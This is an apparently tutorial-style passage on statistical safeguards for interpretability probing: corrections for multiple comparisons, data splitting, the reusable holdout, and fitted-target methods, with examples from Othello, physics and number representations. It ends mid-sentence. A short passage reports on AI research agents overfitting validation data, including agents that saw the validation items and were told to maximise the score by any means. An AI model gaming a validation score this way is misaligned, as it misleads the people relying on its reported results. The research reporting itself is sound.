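The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the family-wise error below the chosen level, however the tests depend on one another. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), a probing study with 120 tests, used a threshold of 0.01/120 for each. With 200 candidates and 1,000 independent items, a 5% level becomes 0.00025 per test, and the best candidate needs an accuracy of about 0.555 to be significant. The drawback is that the correction counts near-duplicates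 as separate tests, so a researcher who adds ten slight variants of each target faces a stricter threshold even though the variants add almost no chance of a lucky result.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It ranks the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is no more than i/K times the chosen rate, and accepts every result up to that rank. Suppose the seven Othello targets had p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. At 5%, Bonferroni accepts only the first, since 0.05/7 is about 0.007. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts the first three, since 0.012 is below 3/7 of 0.05 and 0.03 is just above 4/7 of it. The procedure suits a researcher who wants a list of readable variables or layers and can tolerate a few mistakes in it. It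 is less suitable when the search will return a single winner, because that winner could be one of the mistakes. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) used it for tests across layers. The procedure's guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular sense.

For a single winner among correlated candidates, the best choice is usually a permutation test on the maximum score. A family-wise error happens exactly when the highest of the useless scores passes the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, explains. So one only needs to know how high the maximum gets by luck, and one can find out by rerunning the search on scrambled data:

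1. Run the whole search and record the winning score.
2. Pair each game's activations with the board record of another game, chosen at random. Move whole games, and keep all the candidate targets for a game together.
3. Run the whole search again, refitting every probe at every layer and setting, and record the new winning score.
4. Repeat this B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of scrambled winners at least as good as the real one) / (B + 1).

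Moving whole games preserves the dependence between moves, and keeping the targets together preserves the dependence between candidates. The scores of near-duplicates then rise and fall together and hardly affect the maximum, so nobody has to work out how many candidates are distinct. If 200 candidates were ten copies each of 20 distinct ones, the 5% threshold on 1,000 items would be about 0.544, compared with 0.555 under a Bonferroni correction for all 200.

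In Othello, the scrambled maximum is a useless threshold if the seven targets include whose turn it is, which depends only on the move number. Scrambling games leaves the move numbers aligned, so a probe can still predict the turn perfectly. The scrambled maximum is then always 100%, and no target can beat it. Targets with very unequal numbers of yes and no labels cause a milder version of the same problem. One solution is to convert each candidate's score to a p-value using its own scrambled scores, then take the smallest p-value instead of the largest score. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes this alternative. It requires many scrambles because p-values from a few are coarse.

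Refitting thousands of probes can take little compute if they are fitted by least squares. Their predictions are a matrix times the labels, and the matrix depends only on the activations, so it can be reused for every permutation and every target. *Excess Separability* (2026) computes the matrix once and then does each permutation with a single multiplication. The paper estimates that this takes a few seconds on a laptop for 24 layers and 1,000 permutations. Probes fitted by logistic regression have no such shortcut.

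Robbani's study applies this test to a search over places in a network instead of definitions. Robbani compared the distances between demographic groups in a language model's activations with the distances between their real survey answers, at 1,024 attention heads (components that move information between tokens). When the group labels were scrambled, the 95th percentile of the best head's correlation was still 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group. With the real labels, the best heads scored 0.45 to 0.74 and passed the test for all six types. A score that passes can still be too high, because the test only establishes that it beats luck. When Robbani chose the head on some of the data and scored it on the rest, the 0.74 fell to about 0.6 and the 0.45 fell to between 0.21 and 0.32.

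### Why a corrected result can still be uninformative

These corrections all compare the best-scoring target with what chance would produce, but a target can beat chance even in a network that has learned nothing. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), correction would remove the spurious correlations it reports in a randomised language model, but not effects that are large relative to chance yet ordinary for a random network.

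For example, Li's linear probes on the Othello network with random weights beat the strategy of always answering "empty" by at least 24 points. Even with only 1,000 independent items, that gap would be fifteen standard deviations, which would remain significant after correcting for any list of candidates a person could write. The probes probably succeeded by telling empty squares from occupied ones, since a network with random weights still passes on information about which squares have been played. Scrambling the games wouldn't reveal this, because it destroys the link between the activations and the moves that produced them, and a random network has that link too. A smaller K wouldn't help either, since the rigged target w·h from the previous section passes with K = 1.

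## Splitting the data so that the search cannot see the final test

A correction for multiple comparisons raises the bar that the winning definition must clear, but it leaves the winning score too high. To find out how well a linear probe really reads the winner, a researcher needs data that played no part in the choice. With 1,000 Othello games, the procedure could be:

1. Before looking at any games, put 600 at random in a training set, 200 in a selection set and 200 in a final test set.
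2. Fit probes on the training games for every candidate definition, layer and regularisation strength.
3. Score all the probes on the selection games and pick the best combination.
4. Write down the winner, score it once on the final test games and report the result, whatever it is.

Anything that could influence the choice has to happen before step 4. Checking which boards make a neuron most active, as Nanda did, is fine on the training games but not on the final test games.

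### The winner's curse

A definition can score highest on the selection set because the probe predicts it well or because of chance, and chance has usually raised the winning score somewhat. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize.

Choosing the highest-scoring definition inflates its measured accuracy even when all the candidates are good. Suppose a probe reads ten definitions with a true accuracy of 90% each, and the selection set has 400 independent items. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 92.3% on average, but its expected accuracy on new data is still 90%. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) gives a simple argument for why this is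 hard to avoid. If K options are equally good, and their estimates are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the best estimate is too optimistic with probability 1 − (1/2)^K. For seven options, that is 99.2%.

The curse nearly disappears when one candidate is far ahead, as mine/yours was in Othello.

### Nested cross-validation

A dataset of 1,000 games is large enough to set aside 400, but many datasets are much smaller. Cross-validation makes better use of small datasets. For example, the researcher divides the data into five groups, fits the probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been scored. However, if the researcher uses cross-validated scores to pick the best target, the winner's score is as biased as any other score used to pick a winner.

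Varma and Simon measured the bias on pure noise. They generated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features each, assigned half the samples to each of two classes, and tuned a classifier to minimise its cross-validated error. The best setting's cross-validated error averaged 37.8% across datasets, although the true error was 50%. In 18.5% of the datasets it was below 30%.

The remedy is to put the whole search inside another round of cross-validation:

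1. Divide the games into five groups and set one aside.
2. Run the entire search on the other four, using cross-validation within them to choose the definition, layer and regularisation.
3. Refit the winner on those four groups and score it on the group set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other groups set aside, and average the five scores.

Varma and Simon's version, which set aside one sample at a time, gave an average error of 54.2% on the noise. They attributed the excess over 50% to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't be the reason, since every classifier has a true error of 50% on noise. A more likely reason is that removing a sample leaves its class in the minority, 19 to 20, which biases the classifier towards the other class. Setting aside larger groups with balanced classes avoids this.

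The average from nested cross-validation describes the search procedure, because the five runs may select different definitions. If they all select mine/yours, the average is a fair estimate for that definition. If they select five different definitions, the search hasn't identified a single best definition, even if the average is high.

*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) compares the nested procedure with a common shortcut, which is to tune once on all the data and then cross-validate with the settings fixed. Cawley and Talbot tuned only two settings, yet the shortcut gave a lower error estimate on all 13 datasets. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points and was often as large as the differences between competing algorithms.

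Cawley and Talbot also found that searching a flexible family of models can lead to a worse choice, which a clean final test will reveal but not correct. One of their classifiers had a single scale for all its inputs, and another had a separate scale for each input. The second could imitate the first exactly, so its best settings had to be at least as good. After tuning, it had the better selection score on 11 of the 13 datasets but the worse test error on ten. On heart disease data, its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simpler classifier. A search over formulas with many adjustable constants runs the same risk. More selection data helps reduce it. When they enlarged the selection set from 64 items to 256, the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the best ones.

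### Splitting by game or by person

Splitting the data works only if the parts don't share near-copies of the same items. Each Othello game therefore has to go entirely into one part. Different games often begin with the same few moves, so a careful researcher also removes those repeated openings from the final test.

The effect can be extreme in language models. Suppose a researcher has 50 sentences about each of 300 people and wants to know whether a layer with 512 activations encodes their birth years. If she shuffles the sentences before dividing them, the same people appear in every part. As long as each person's sentences produce similar activations, and the 300 average vectors are linearly independent, a linear probe can learn any assignment of numbers to people. It will predict the birth years in the test sentences, but it would do equally well if she replaced each person's birth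 year with a random number. Keeping all the sentences about a person in the same part prevents this. For a network trained on simulated physics, the equivalent is to keep each trajectory in one part.

### Holding out variables as well as games

Testing on new games can't detect a definition tailored to particular variables. If a search over the seven Othello targets can choose a different target for each square, it has 7⁶⁴ (about 10⁵⁴) possible results. A set of choices that fits the quirks of the 64 squares will probably still work in new games, because the squares are the same. But it gives no rule for choosing the target for a square that the search didn't include.

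A held-out parameterization test checks for such a rule. The researcher chooses a definition on some variables and applies it unchanged to others. To decide between absolute colour (black/white/empty) and relative colour (mine/yours/empty), the steps are:

1. Assign 32 squares to the choice and keep the other 32 for the test.
2. For the first 32 squares, fit probes under both definitions on the training games and compare their average accuracy on the selection games.
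3. Write down the winning rule, including any constants, and the layer.
4. Label the other 32 squares by that rule, fit new probes for them on the training games, and score these on the final test games.

The probes need new weights because the network stores each square in its own directions, but the rule stays fixed. Scoring the rejected rule on the same squares also helps, because the difference between the two scores shows whether the choice mattered. Based on the published averages over all 64 squares, relative colour should score more than twenty points higher in both halves.

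The test is more demanding when the rule contains fitted numbers. For example, a network might store 20 distances, and a search using ten of them might find that probes predict best when the distances are raised to the power 2.3. If the network really uses that power, it should also work well for the other ten. If 2.3 was only a compromise that happened to fit the first ten, squaring the other ten may work better.

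In Othello, though, the test may be too easy. A half-turn or a reflection in either diagonal leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged, so the 64 squares fall into only 20 groups of equivalent squares. A random split will put members of most groups on both sides. Choosing the rule on one set of groups and testing it on another makes the test harder. Even then, relative colour is useful to the network for the same reason on every square, so success on 32 new squares is much weaker evidence than 32 independent successes.

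A researcher can run the same test across networks by choosing the rule on three networks trained from different random starting weights, then applying it to three more, again refitting only the probes. This rules out a definition that works only because of an accident of one training run. Hazineh and colleagues did something close to this when they confirmed mine/yours on their own network, after Nanda had found the definition on Li's. Networks with the same design and training data still share a lot, so a network trained on another turn-based game would be a stiffer test.

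A rule that uses the activations, like the rigged target w·h, can pass all these tests, so only the definition of the candidate family can exclude it.

### What happens when the final test is not final

If the final score disappoints and the researcher goes back to searching, the final test set becomes another selection set. This can inflate the score much more than picking the best of a fixed list does. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training items, 10,000 held-out items and 10,000 features, all pure noise. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then let the 500 with the strongest training correlations vote. The vote scored over 63% on the held-out items and 50% on new ones. The best of 10,000 useless classifiers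 fixed in advance would reach only about 52% on the held-out items. The vote's score was more inflated because it combined hundreds of features that each matched the held-out labels slightly by chance. A researcher who builds a formula term by term, keeping each term that improves the final score, does something similar.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is the reusable holdout, a program that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

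1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as the accuracy of a particular probe.
2. The program computes it on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, plus some random noise, the program returns the training value.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out value with noise added, subtracts one from a budget and draws fresh noise for the threshold.
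5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst thus learns from most answers only that the training value was about right, and the noise hides the influence of any single held-out item. In the simulation, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting, and the analyst still found a good classifier when 20 of the features did predict the label. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of answers counted against the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

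That guarantee requires more data than most probing studies have. For 200 questions, a budget of 10, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, the paper's theorem requires about 15 million independent items. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and chose looser ones for their simulation. Telling the analyst only pass or fail requires far less data. With 200 such answers, the analyst can reach at most 2²⁰⁰ − 1 different definitions, and by the Hoeffding bound in the previous section, about 7,100 items are enough for the same error and confidence.

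In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents search for better machine-learning models and told each agent after every attempt only whether it had beaten its previous best. With 50 attempts, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation items, their bound puts every best-so-far score within 4.7 points of its true value. On all eight tasks, these agents did as well as agents that saw full scores.

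### How much harm reuse does in practice

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, with less overfitting than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used image collections, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, whereas overfitting to the old tests should have made recent gains smaller on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

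In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem of harder images by using 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test data during a competition, while a private part decides the final ranking. In all but five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within two points and as likely to be negative as positive. Of those five, one had a faulty split, three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 items, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

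Later work also finds that dataset size matters. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and compared choosing the best of 30 settings on the test set with choosing it on separate data. Using the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images, but by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a language task with 2,767 examples. The ranking of the models hardly changed as long as all of them were tuned the same way. But the settings were drawn at random, and a search that learns from each score could overfit more. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that AI research agents do overfit as the search gets longer if they use the same validation set to guide the search and to pick the winner.

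Many probing datasets are closer to the small language task than to ImageNet, especially after accounting for correlated labels. A few points of inflation wouldn't undermine the Othello result, but they could easily change whether the search picks distance or squared distance.

Bertran and colleagues argue that reusing validation data does little harm when the winner can be described briefly. Fresh agents given only a 32-token description of a winning strategy, and no validation data, came close to or beat the original result in 38 of 41 cases. In a separate experiment, agents could see the validation items and were told to maximise the score by any means. They overfitted badly at 38 of 102 checkpoints, and those gains vanished when a fresh agent worked from a short description. By this argument, reuse should do less harm when the winning target is as simple as "mine or yours" than when it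 is a formula with a dozen fitted constants, which takes much longer to describe.

Researchers working with Othello have little reason to reuse a test set, since a program can quickly generate another thousand random games. When the labels come from surveys or human annotators, researchers may be unable to get a second test set.

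## Searching over transformations and rival physical quantities

A researcher often knows which quantity a network has to track, such as the distance between two bodies, but not in what form the network stores it. The researcher then searches over transformations of that quantity, such as its square or its logarithm. The search is harder when the candidates are different physical quantities that all follow from the same data, such as the force on a planet and the shape of its orbit.

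### Listing the forms by hand

The simplest method is to write down a few transformations, train a probe on each and compare the scores on held-out data. For a positive number x, a reasonable list is x, x², √x, 1/x, 1/x² and log x. An angle θ needs a pair of targets, cos θ and sin θ, because θ jumps from 360° to 0° when the direction it describes has barely changed. A list like this is short enough to publish in full, and every entry can be interpreted.

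Its weakness is that the entries can be nearly the same variable, as distance and its square were in the earlier example. Inputs that cover a wide range can help separate them. If a distance r is spread evenly between 1 and 2, a linear function of r predicts 1/r² with an R² of 0.93, but if r runs from 1 to 10, the R² drops to 0.47. A linear function of r still predicts r² with an R² of 0.96 over the wider range. When two candidates remain this closely correlated, the difference between their scores matters much more than how high either score is.

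### The Taylor probe

A researcher who doesn't want to guess the form of the transformation can fit it by choosing some basis functions, such as powers of the quantity, and estimating from the data how to combine them.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark developed such a method in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024). They call it the Taylor probe. It takes a quantity I that a network might compute on the way to its answer, and looks for a polynomial

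f(I) = a₁I + a₂I² + … + aₙIⁿ

that a linear probe can predict from the activations. If I is bounded, a polynomial of high enough degree can approximate any continuous function of it, so in principle the method covers logarithms, square roots and everything else on a hand-made list.

Ordinary regression can't do this job. If it could choose the coefficients of the target as well as the weights of the probe, it would set them all to zero and make no errors. The Taylor probe uses canonical correlation analysis instead, a technique from the 1930s for finding what two sets of variables have in common. It works as follows:

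1. For each input, record the p activations and the q basis functions, and subtract the mean of each.
2. Find the weighted sum of the activations and the weighted sum of the basis functions that have the highest possible correlation with each other. This is the first canonical correlation.
3. Square it. The result is the R² with which a linear probe predicts the fitted target.

Rescaling either sum leaves the correlation unchanged, so shrinking the target toward zero gains nothing. The search also needs no trial and error, because the squared correlations are the eigenvalues of a matrix with only q rows and columns (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024, *Canonical Correlation Analysis*).

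Kantamneni and colleagues first tried the probe on a simple task. They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers and 2 to 32 activations per position, on series of pairs (x, y) with y = wx. The slope w differed between series, so a network had to infer it from the earlier pairs. Larger networks mostly encoded w linearly, three networks showed signs of encoding w², and many of the small ones encoded neither. Raising the degree above 2 added little.

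Fitting the form of f risks choosing a function that discards information about w. In the networks with w², a high score for f(w) = w² doesn't mean that the activations contain w, because the sign of w can't be recovered from w². When Kantamneni and colleagues edited these networks' activations to represent a slope of 0.5, the outputs corresponded to slopes of both 0.5 and −0.5. Anyone using a fitted target should plot f and check that it never takes the same value twice over the range of the data, because otherwise the search may have replaced the original target with one that is easier to predict.

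### What canonical correlation finds in noise

Kantamneni and colleagues probed the networks on data from the training distribution and mention no held-out set for the probes, so their scores are probably in-sample. Canonical correlation finds a relationship even between unrelated sets of numbers, so how much this matters depends on the number of samples and variables.

The size of that spurious relationship has a formula, which Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017) give in *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors*. Take n independent samples of p activations and q basis functions that have nothing to do with each other, and let a = p/n and b = q/n. If all the variables are Gaussian and a + b is less than 1, the largest squared canonical correlation is close to

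(√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)))².

For a layer with 512 activations, the formula gives these values:

| Basis functions (q) | n = 2,000 | n = 20,000 | n = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.007 |

For the first entry, a = 0.256 and b = 0.0025, so the two square roots are 0.505 and 0.043, and the square of their sum is 0.30. The proof assumes that p and q both grow in proportion to n, so the values for q = 5 are approximate and slightly too high.

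Most of that 0.30 comes from the probe. A linear probe with a fixed, meaningless target would get an average R² of 512/1,999, or about 0.26, on the 2,000 samples used to fit it. Five adjustable coefficients in the target add about 0.04, and 200 add about 0.3. When p + q reaches n, which here takes 1,488 basis functions, some combination of basis functions matches some combination of activations exactly.

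Real relationships also look stronger than they are. By another formula from Bao and colleagues, a true squared correlation of 0.5 is measured as about 0.63 with five basis functions and 2,000 samples, and as 0.69 with 200 basis functions and the same number of samples. With 200 basis functions, a relationship with a true value below about 0.20 can't be detected from the top score, because noise alone would produce the same score.

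The risk of overfitting was low for the small transformers because they had at most 32 activations and Kantamneni and colleagues used 5,000 series, which puts the noise value at about 0.01. Applying the same method to a language model with thousands of activations requires either far more independent samples or a held-out set. With a held-out set, the researcher fits both sums on the training data, freezes all the coefficients and computes the correlation on the new data, where unrelated variables have a correlation close to zero.

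A flexible family can fit a random network even on held-out data. If I is the only input that varies, one random activation might be tanh(3I + 1), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. A polynomial of high enough degree can approximate that curve as closely as one likes, so the Taylor probe will have an R² near 1 even on new data. Fitting the coefficients has then reproduced the rigged target w·h. Keeping the degree low limits this problem, as does fitting the coefficients on some variables and applying them unchanged to others.

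### Three ways to simulate a spring

Kantamneni and colleagues then studied a problem where the rival targets were different physical quantities. A mass on a spring obeys the equation ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0, where x is its position, ω₀ sets how fast it oscillates and γ sets how strongly friction damps it. They trained 25 transformers, of the same sizes as before, on 5,000 undamped series of 65 steps each to predict the next position and velocity from the earlier ones.

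A program could make this prediction in several ways. The equation says that the rate of change of the state (position and velocity) is a 2×2 matrix A times the state. If Δt is the time between steps, three standard numerical methods use three different intermediate quantities:

- The linear multistep method combines several past states, using the matrix AΔt.
- The Taylor expansion method adds up powers of AΔt applied to the latest state. Kantamneni and colleagues used (AΔt)³ as its signature.
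- The matrix exponential method multiplies the latest state by e^(AΔt), which gives the exact answer in one step.

They used only linear probes here, without the polynomial fit. They measured how well a probe could read each intermediate and whether networks that encoded it better also predicted better. They then reversed the probe and measured how much of the variance in the activations the intermediate explained. Finally, they replaced a layer's activations with those the reversed probe predicted from the intermediate, and counted the networks that still did better than guessing the mean. The encoding and variance figures are the best from any network.

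| Measure | AΔt | (AΔt)³ | e^(AΔt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Variance of activations explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that survived replacement | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Encoding, damped spring | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Correlation, damped spring | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Variance explained, damped spring | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

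An R² of 0.66 is probably not a discovery here, although it is about 66 times the noise value and a researcher who had considered only the multistep method could easily have reported it as one. Kantamneni and colleagues showed why by generating artificial activations from e^(AΔt) alone and probing them for the other two intermediates. The encoding and variance scores were both close to those from the real networks. The matrix exponential e^(AΔt) is the infinite sum 1 + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + (AΔt)³/6 + …, so it is related to both AΔt and (AΔt)³, which may score well merely as its by-products.

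Anyone with a leading candidate can easily run this check. It is more convincing when run in both directions, since activations generated from AΔt might also give e^(AΔt) a high score. Here the interventions also favoured the matrix exponential. Replacing activations using e^(AΔt) damaged the predictions about a tenth as much as using either rival. In another test, Kantamneni and colleagues altered Δt inside the intermediate and checked whether the network predicted as though the time step had changed. The matrix exponential worked best even in the network whose activations the other two intermediates explained best.

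The damped spring gave much weaker results. All three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the activations, and e^(AΔt) was only just ahead of AΔt. This may be partly because Kantamneni and colleagues used shorter time steps to stop the motion from dying out too soon, so the angle ω₀Δt ran only from 0 to about 0.48 radians instead of through a full turn. A linear probe given sin θ predicts θ with an R² of 0.61 over a full turn but above 0.999 between 0 and 0.48, so the exact method and the approximate ones are hard to tell apart in that range.

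Kantamneni and colleagues also suggest that the network may be using a method other than their three candidates. Short steps make this more plausible because they make approximate methods more accurate. One candidate will always rank first, even when the network uses none of them. Here, the low share of variance explained was a sign of this problem that the ranking alone would not have shown.

### Force or the shape of the orbit

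A study of planetary motion shows how well a probe can score on the wrong variable. Vafa and colleagues had found that a transformer trained to predict orbits did not appear to use gravitational force. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues asked what such a network might represent instead. They simulated planets on elliptical orbits around a fixed sun and trained transformers to predict the next position, varying the number of past positions given to the network (its context length).

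A network could predict a planet's next position by Newton's method, computing the force from the current position and stepping forward, which requires only the last two positions. With a longer history, it could instead follow Kepler, fitting an ellipse to all the past positions and continuing along it. Liu and colleagues therefore trained linear probes for two groups of targets. The first was the strength of the force and its two components. The second was the lengths of the ellipse's long and short axes and the Laplace-Runge-Lenz vector, which points along the long axis and gives the ellipse's elongation.

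| Context length | R² for force | R² for orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Force can be probed with an R² of 0.9 in a network that represents the orbit almost perfectly, and the orbit can be probed with the same score in a network that represents force almost perfectly. The two groups of quantities depend on each other, and two positions with the time between them are in principle enough to determine the whole orbit. If someone had trained only the network with 100 positions and probed it only for force, the resulting R² of 0.9 would have looked like good evidence that the network had learned Newton's law.

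The difference is easier to see in the unexplained variance, 1 − R². In the short-context network, it is about 10% for the orbit and 0.1% for force. In the long-context network, it is about 10% for force and 0.2% for the orbit. An R² of 0.9 leaves a lot of variance unexplained for data from a noiseless simulation.

Each figure is the best over all layers, and Liu and colleagues probed several places within each layer, so the scores are somewhat too high. They also don't describe a held-out set for the probes. Neither problem is likely to explain the pattern, because the same search gives a different group of targets the higher scores in each network. If force were just easier to read, it would have scored higher in both. Training two networks that should represent different variables is a good way to rule out that explanation.

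Liu and colleagues also probed a longer hand-made list, including r, r², 1/r, 1/r² and 1/r³ for the distance r to the sun, and a, 1/a and 1/a² for the orbit's semi-major axis a. Such lists can contain hidden duplicates. The simulation set the gravitational constant times the sun's mass to 1, so the entries for force strength and 1/r² are the same target.

Other scores that seemed good have turned out to be poor in this setting. Vafa and colleagues' network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and learned a 768-dimensional vector for each bin. Liu and colleagues could read the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of 0.86, but a circular orbit drawn from the predicted coordinates broke up into four blurred clouds. Random vectors would have scored about 0.11 (768/7,000) if the probe was fitted and scored on the same bins.

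*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about orbits, reporting that linear probes recover the inverse-square law with correlations above 0.90 in simulations whose physical parameters lay outside the training range. That test is harder than scoring on familiar data, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. But a correlation of 0.90 is an R² of at most 0.81, and 1/r and 1/r² can correlate with each other at over 0.99 when distances vary by a factor of two. The result would single out the inverse square only if rivals such as 1/r did clearly worse on the same simulations. When several rivals score similarly, variance partitioning can show how much each one explains that the others don't.

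### How language models store numbers

Researchers have searched most thoroughly for the form of a variable in work on how language models represent whole numbers. Linear probes can test whether a model stores a number such as 375 as a position along a line, by predicting its value or its logarithm. Their predictions correlate well with the true values but rarely recover the exact number.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, noticed that models' wrong answers to arithmetic problems tend to be off in one digit, such as 633 for 833. So they probed for individual digits, placing them on a circle so that 9 is next to 0. For a digit d in base b, the probe has two linear targets, cos(2πd/b) and sin(2πd/b). They tried 15 bases, from 2 to 2,000, training on 1,800 numbers and testing on the other 200. In base 10, the probes got every digit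 right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Most other bases stayed below 20%, and base 2,000, which puts the whole number on one circle, was right less than 1% of the time. The other 14 bases are a useful baseline because their targets have the same form and differ only in the base.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) later compared a broader family of forms in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. They tested four on the input vectors for the numbers 0 to 999: linear, logarithmic, binary, and a mixture of sine waves with many periods. They divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested each probe on numbers it had not seen. The sine-wave probe was consistently the most accurate and was nearly perfect in most models. The probes scored zero on random vectors and on real vectors assigned to the wrong numbers, which rules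 out luck. The sine-wave probe did poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B, although that model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. The model must store numbers accurately in some form other than the four tested.

A fitted combination can include both linear and periodic terms. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) modelled the activations for a number a as a weighted sum of a itself and of sines and cosines with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which they call a helix. They then ran three models on sums a + b with the wrong a, inserted the fitted activations for the right one, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. In GPT-J, the real activations raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. The helix still did well when they fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, but it had no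 such effect when they shuffled the numbers before fitting.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also give an example of a high score for an inadequate variable. They fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 and got an R² of 0.997. When they used positions on that line to do addition, fewer than 20% of the answers were right, while GPT-J itself got over 80% right. Exact addition requires errors below 0.5, but the numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of 29 × √0.003, or about 1.6. How high a score must be therefore depends on what the network does with the variable.

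*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) searched over periods by training sine and cosine probes on Llama's activations for a + b at every period from 1 to 150. From about layer 15, the scores peaked at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. At longer periods they were high but spread out, and the choice of 50 and 100 relied partly on earlier work and on the fact that we count in tens. The spread is unavoidable with these data because the sums only went up to 398, and over that range a wave with period 97 is almost the same as one with period 100.

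The problems also had only 397 different sums, far fewer than the 4,096 activations, so with a random split of the problems a probe could partly memorise a value for each sum, as with the birth years in the earlier example. But memorisation would help neighbouring periods about equally, so it can't easily explain sharp peaks at 2, 5 and 10. Testing the probe on sums left out of training would show whether memorisation contributed to them.

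The score used to rank candidates can also mislead a search. A common shortcut is to skip the probes and look for peaks in the Fourier spectrum, which shows how strongly the number vectors vary with each period. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined, but also in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text. The researchers then trained several kinds of network on the same text and used linear probes to predict the last digit of each number. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. An LSTM, which reads text step by step, stayed at chance, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Ranking the networks by that peak would therefore have put the LSTM above the transformer. The LSTM's vectors did vary with the last digit on average,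 but they varied so much for other reasons that the vectors for different digits overlapped.

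## Using symbolic regression to propose a target

Symbolic regression searches mathematical expressions for a short formula that fits data. It can suggest targets nobody had thought of, including ones that combine several quantities, whereas searching a hand-made list or fitting a polynomial in one quantity requires knowing in advance which quantity matters. Kepler did something similar by hand when he found, in Tycho Brahe's observations, that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's radius. A program can try many millions of formulas, which makes it good at producing candidates but also makes a close fit much weaker evidence than it was for Kepler.

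### How the search works

The researcher chooses some input variables, such as masses and distances, and some operators, such as addition, multiplication and sine. Every formula is then a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. For example, m₁ × m₂ has three nodes, one for the multiplication and one for each mass. PySR, an open-source program, uses the number of nodes as its default measure of complexity. As Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes, it imitates evolution:

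1. Start with several separate populations of short random formulas.
2. Draw a few formulas from a population and usually pick the one that fits best, with a penalty for lengths that have become common.
3. Copy it with a random change, such as replacing + with ×. Occasionally, swap branches between two good formulas instead. The new formulas replace the oldest ones.
4. After many rounds, simplify the formulas algebraically and tune their constants numerically.
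5. Move some formulas between populations and repeat.

The result is a trade-off curve, a list of the most accurate formula found at each complexity. A common way to choose from it is to take the formula with the highest score, where

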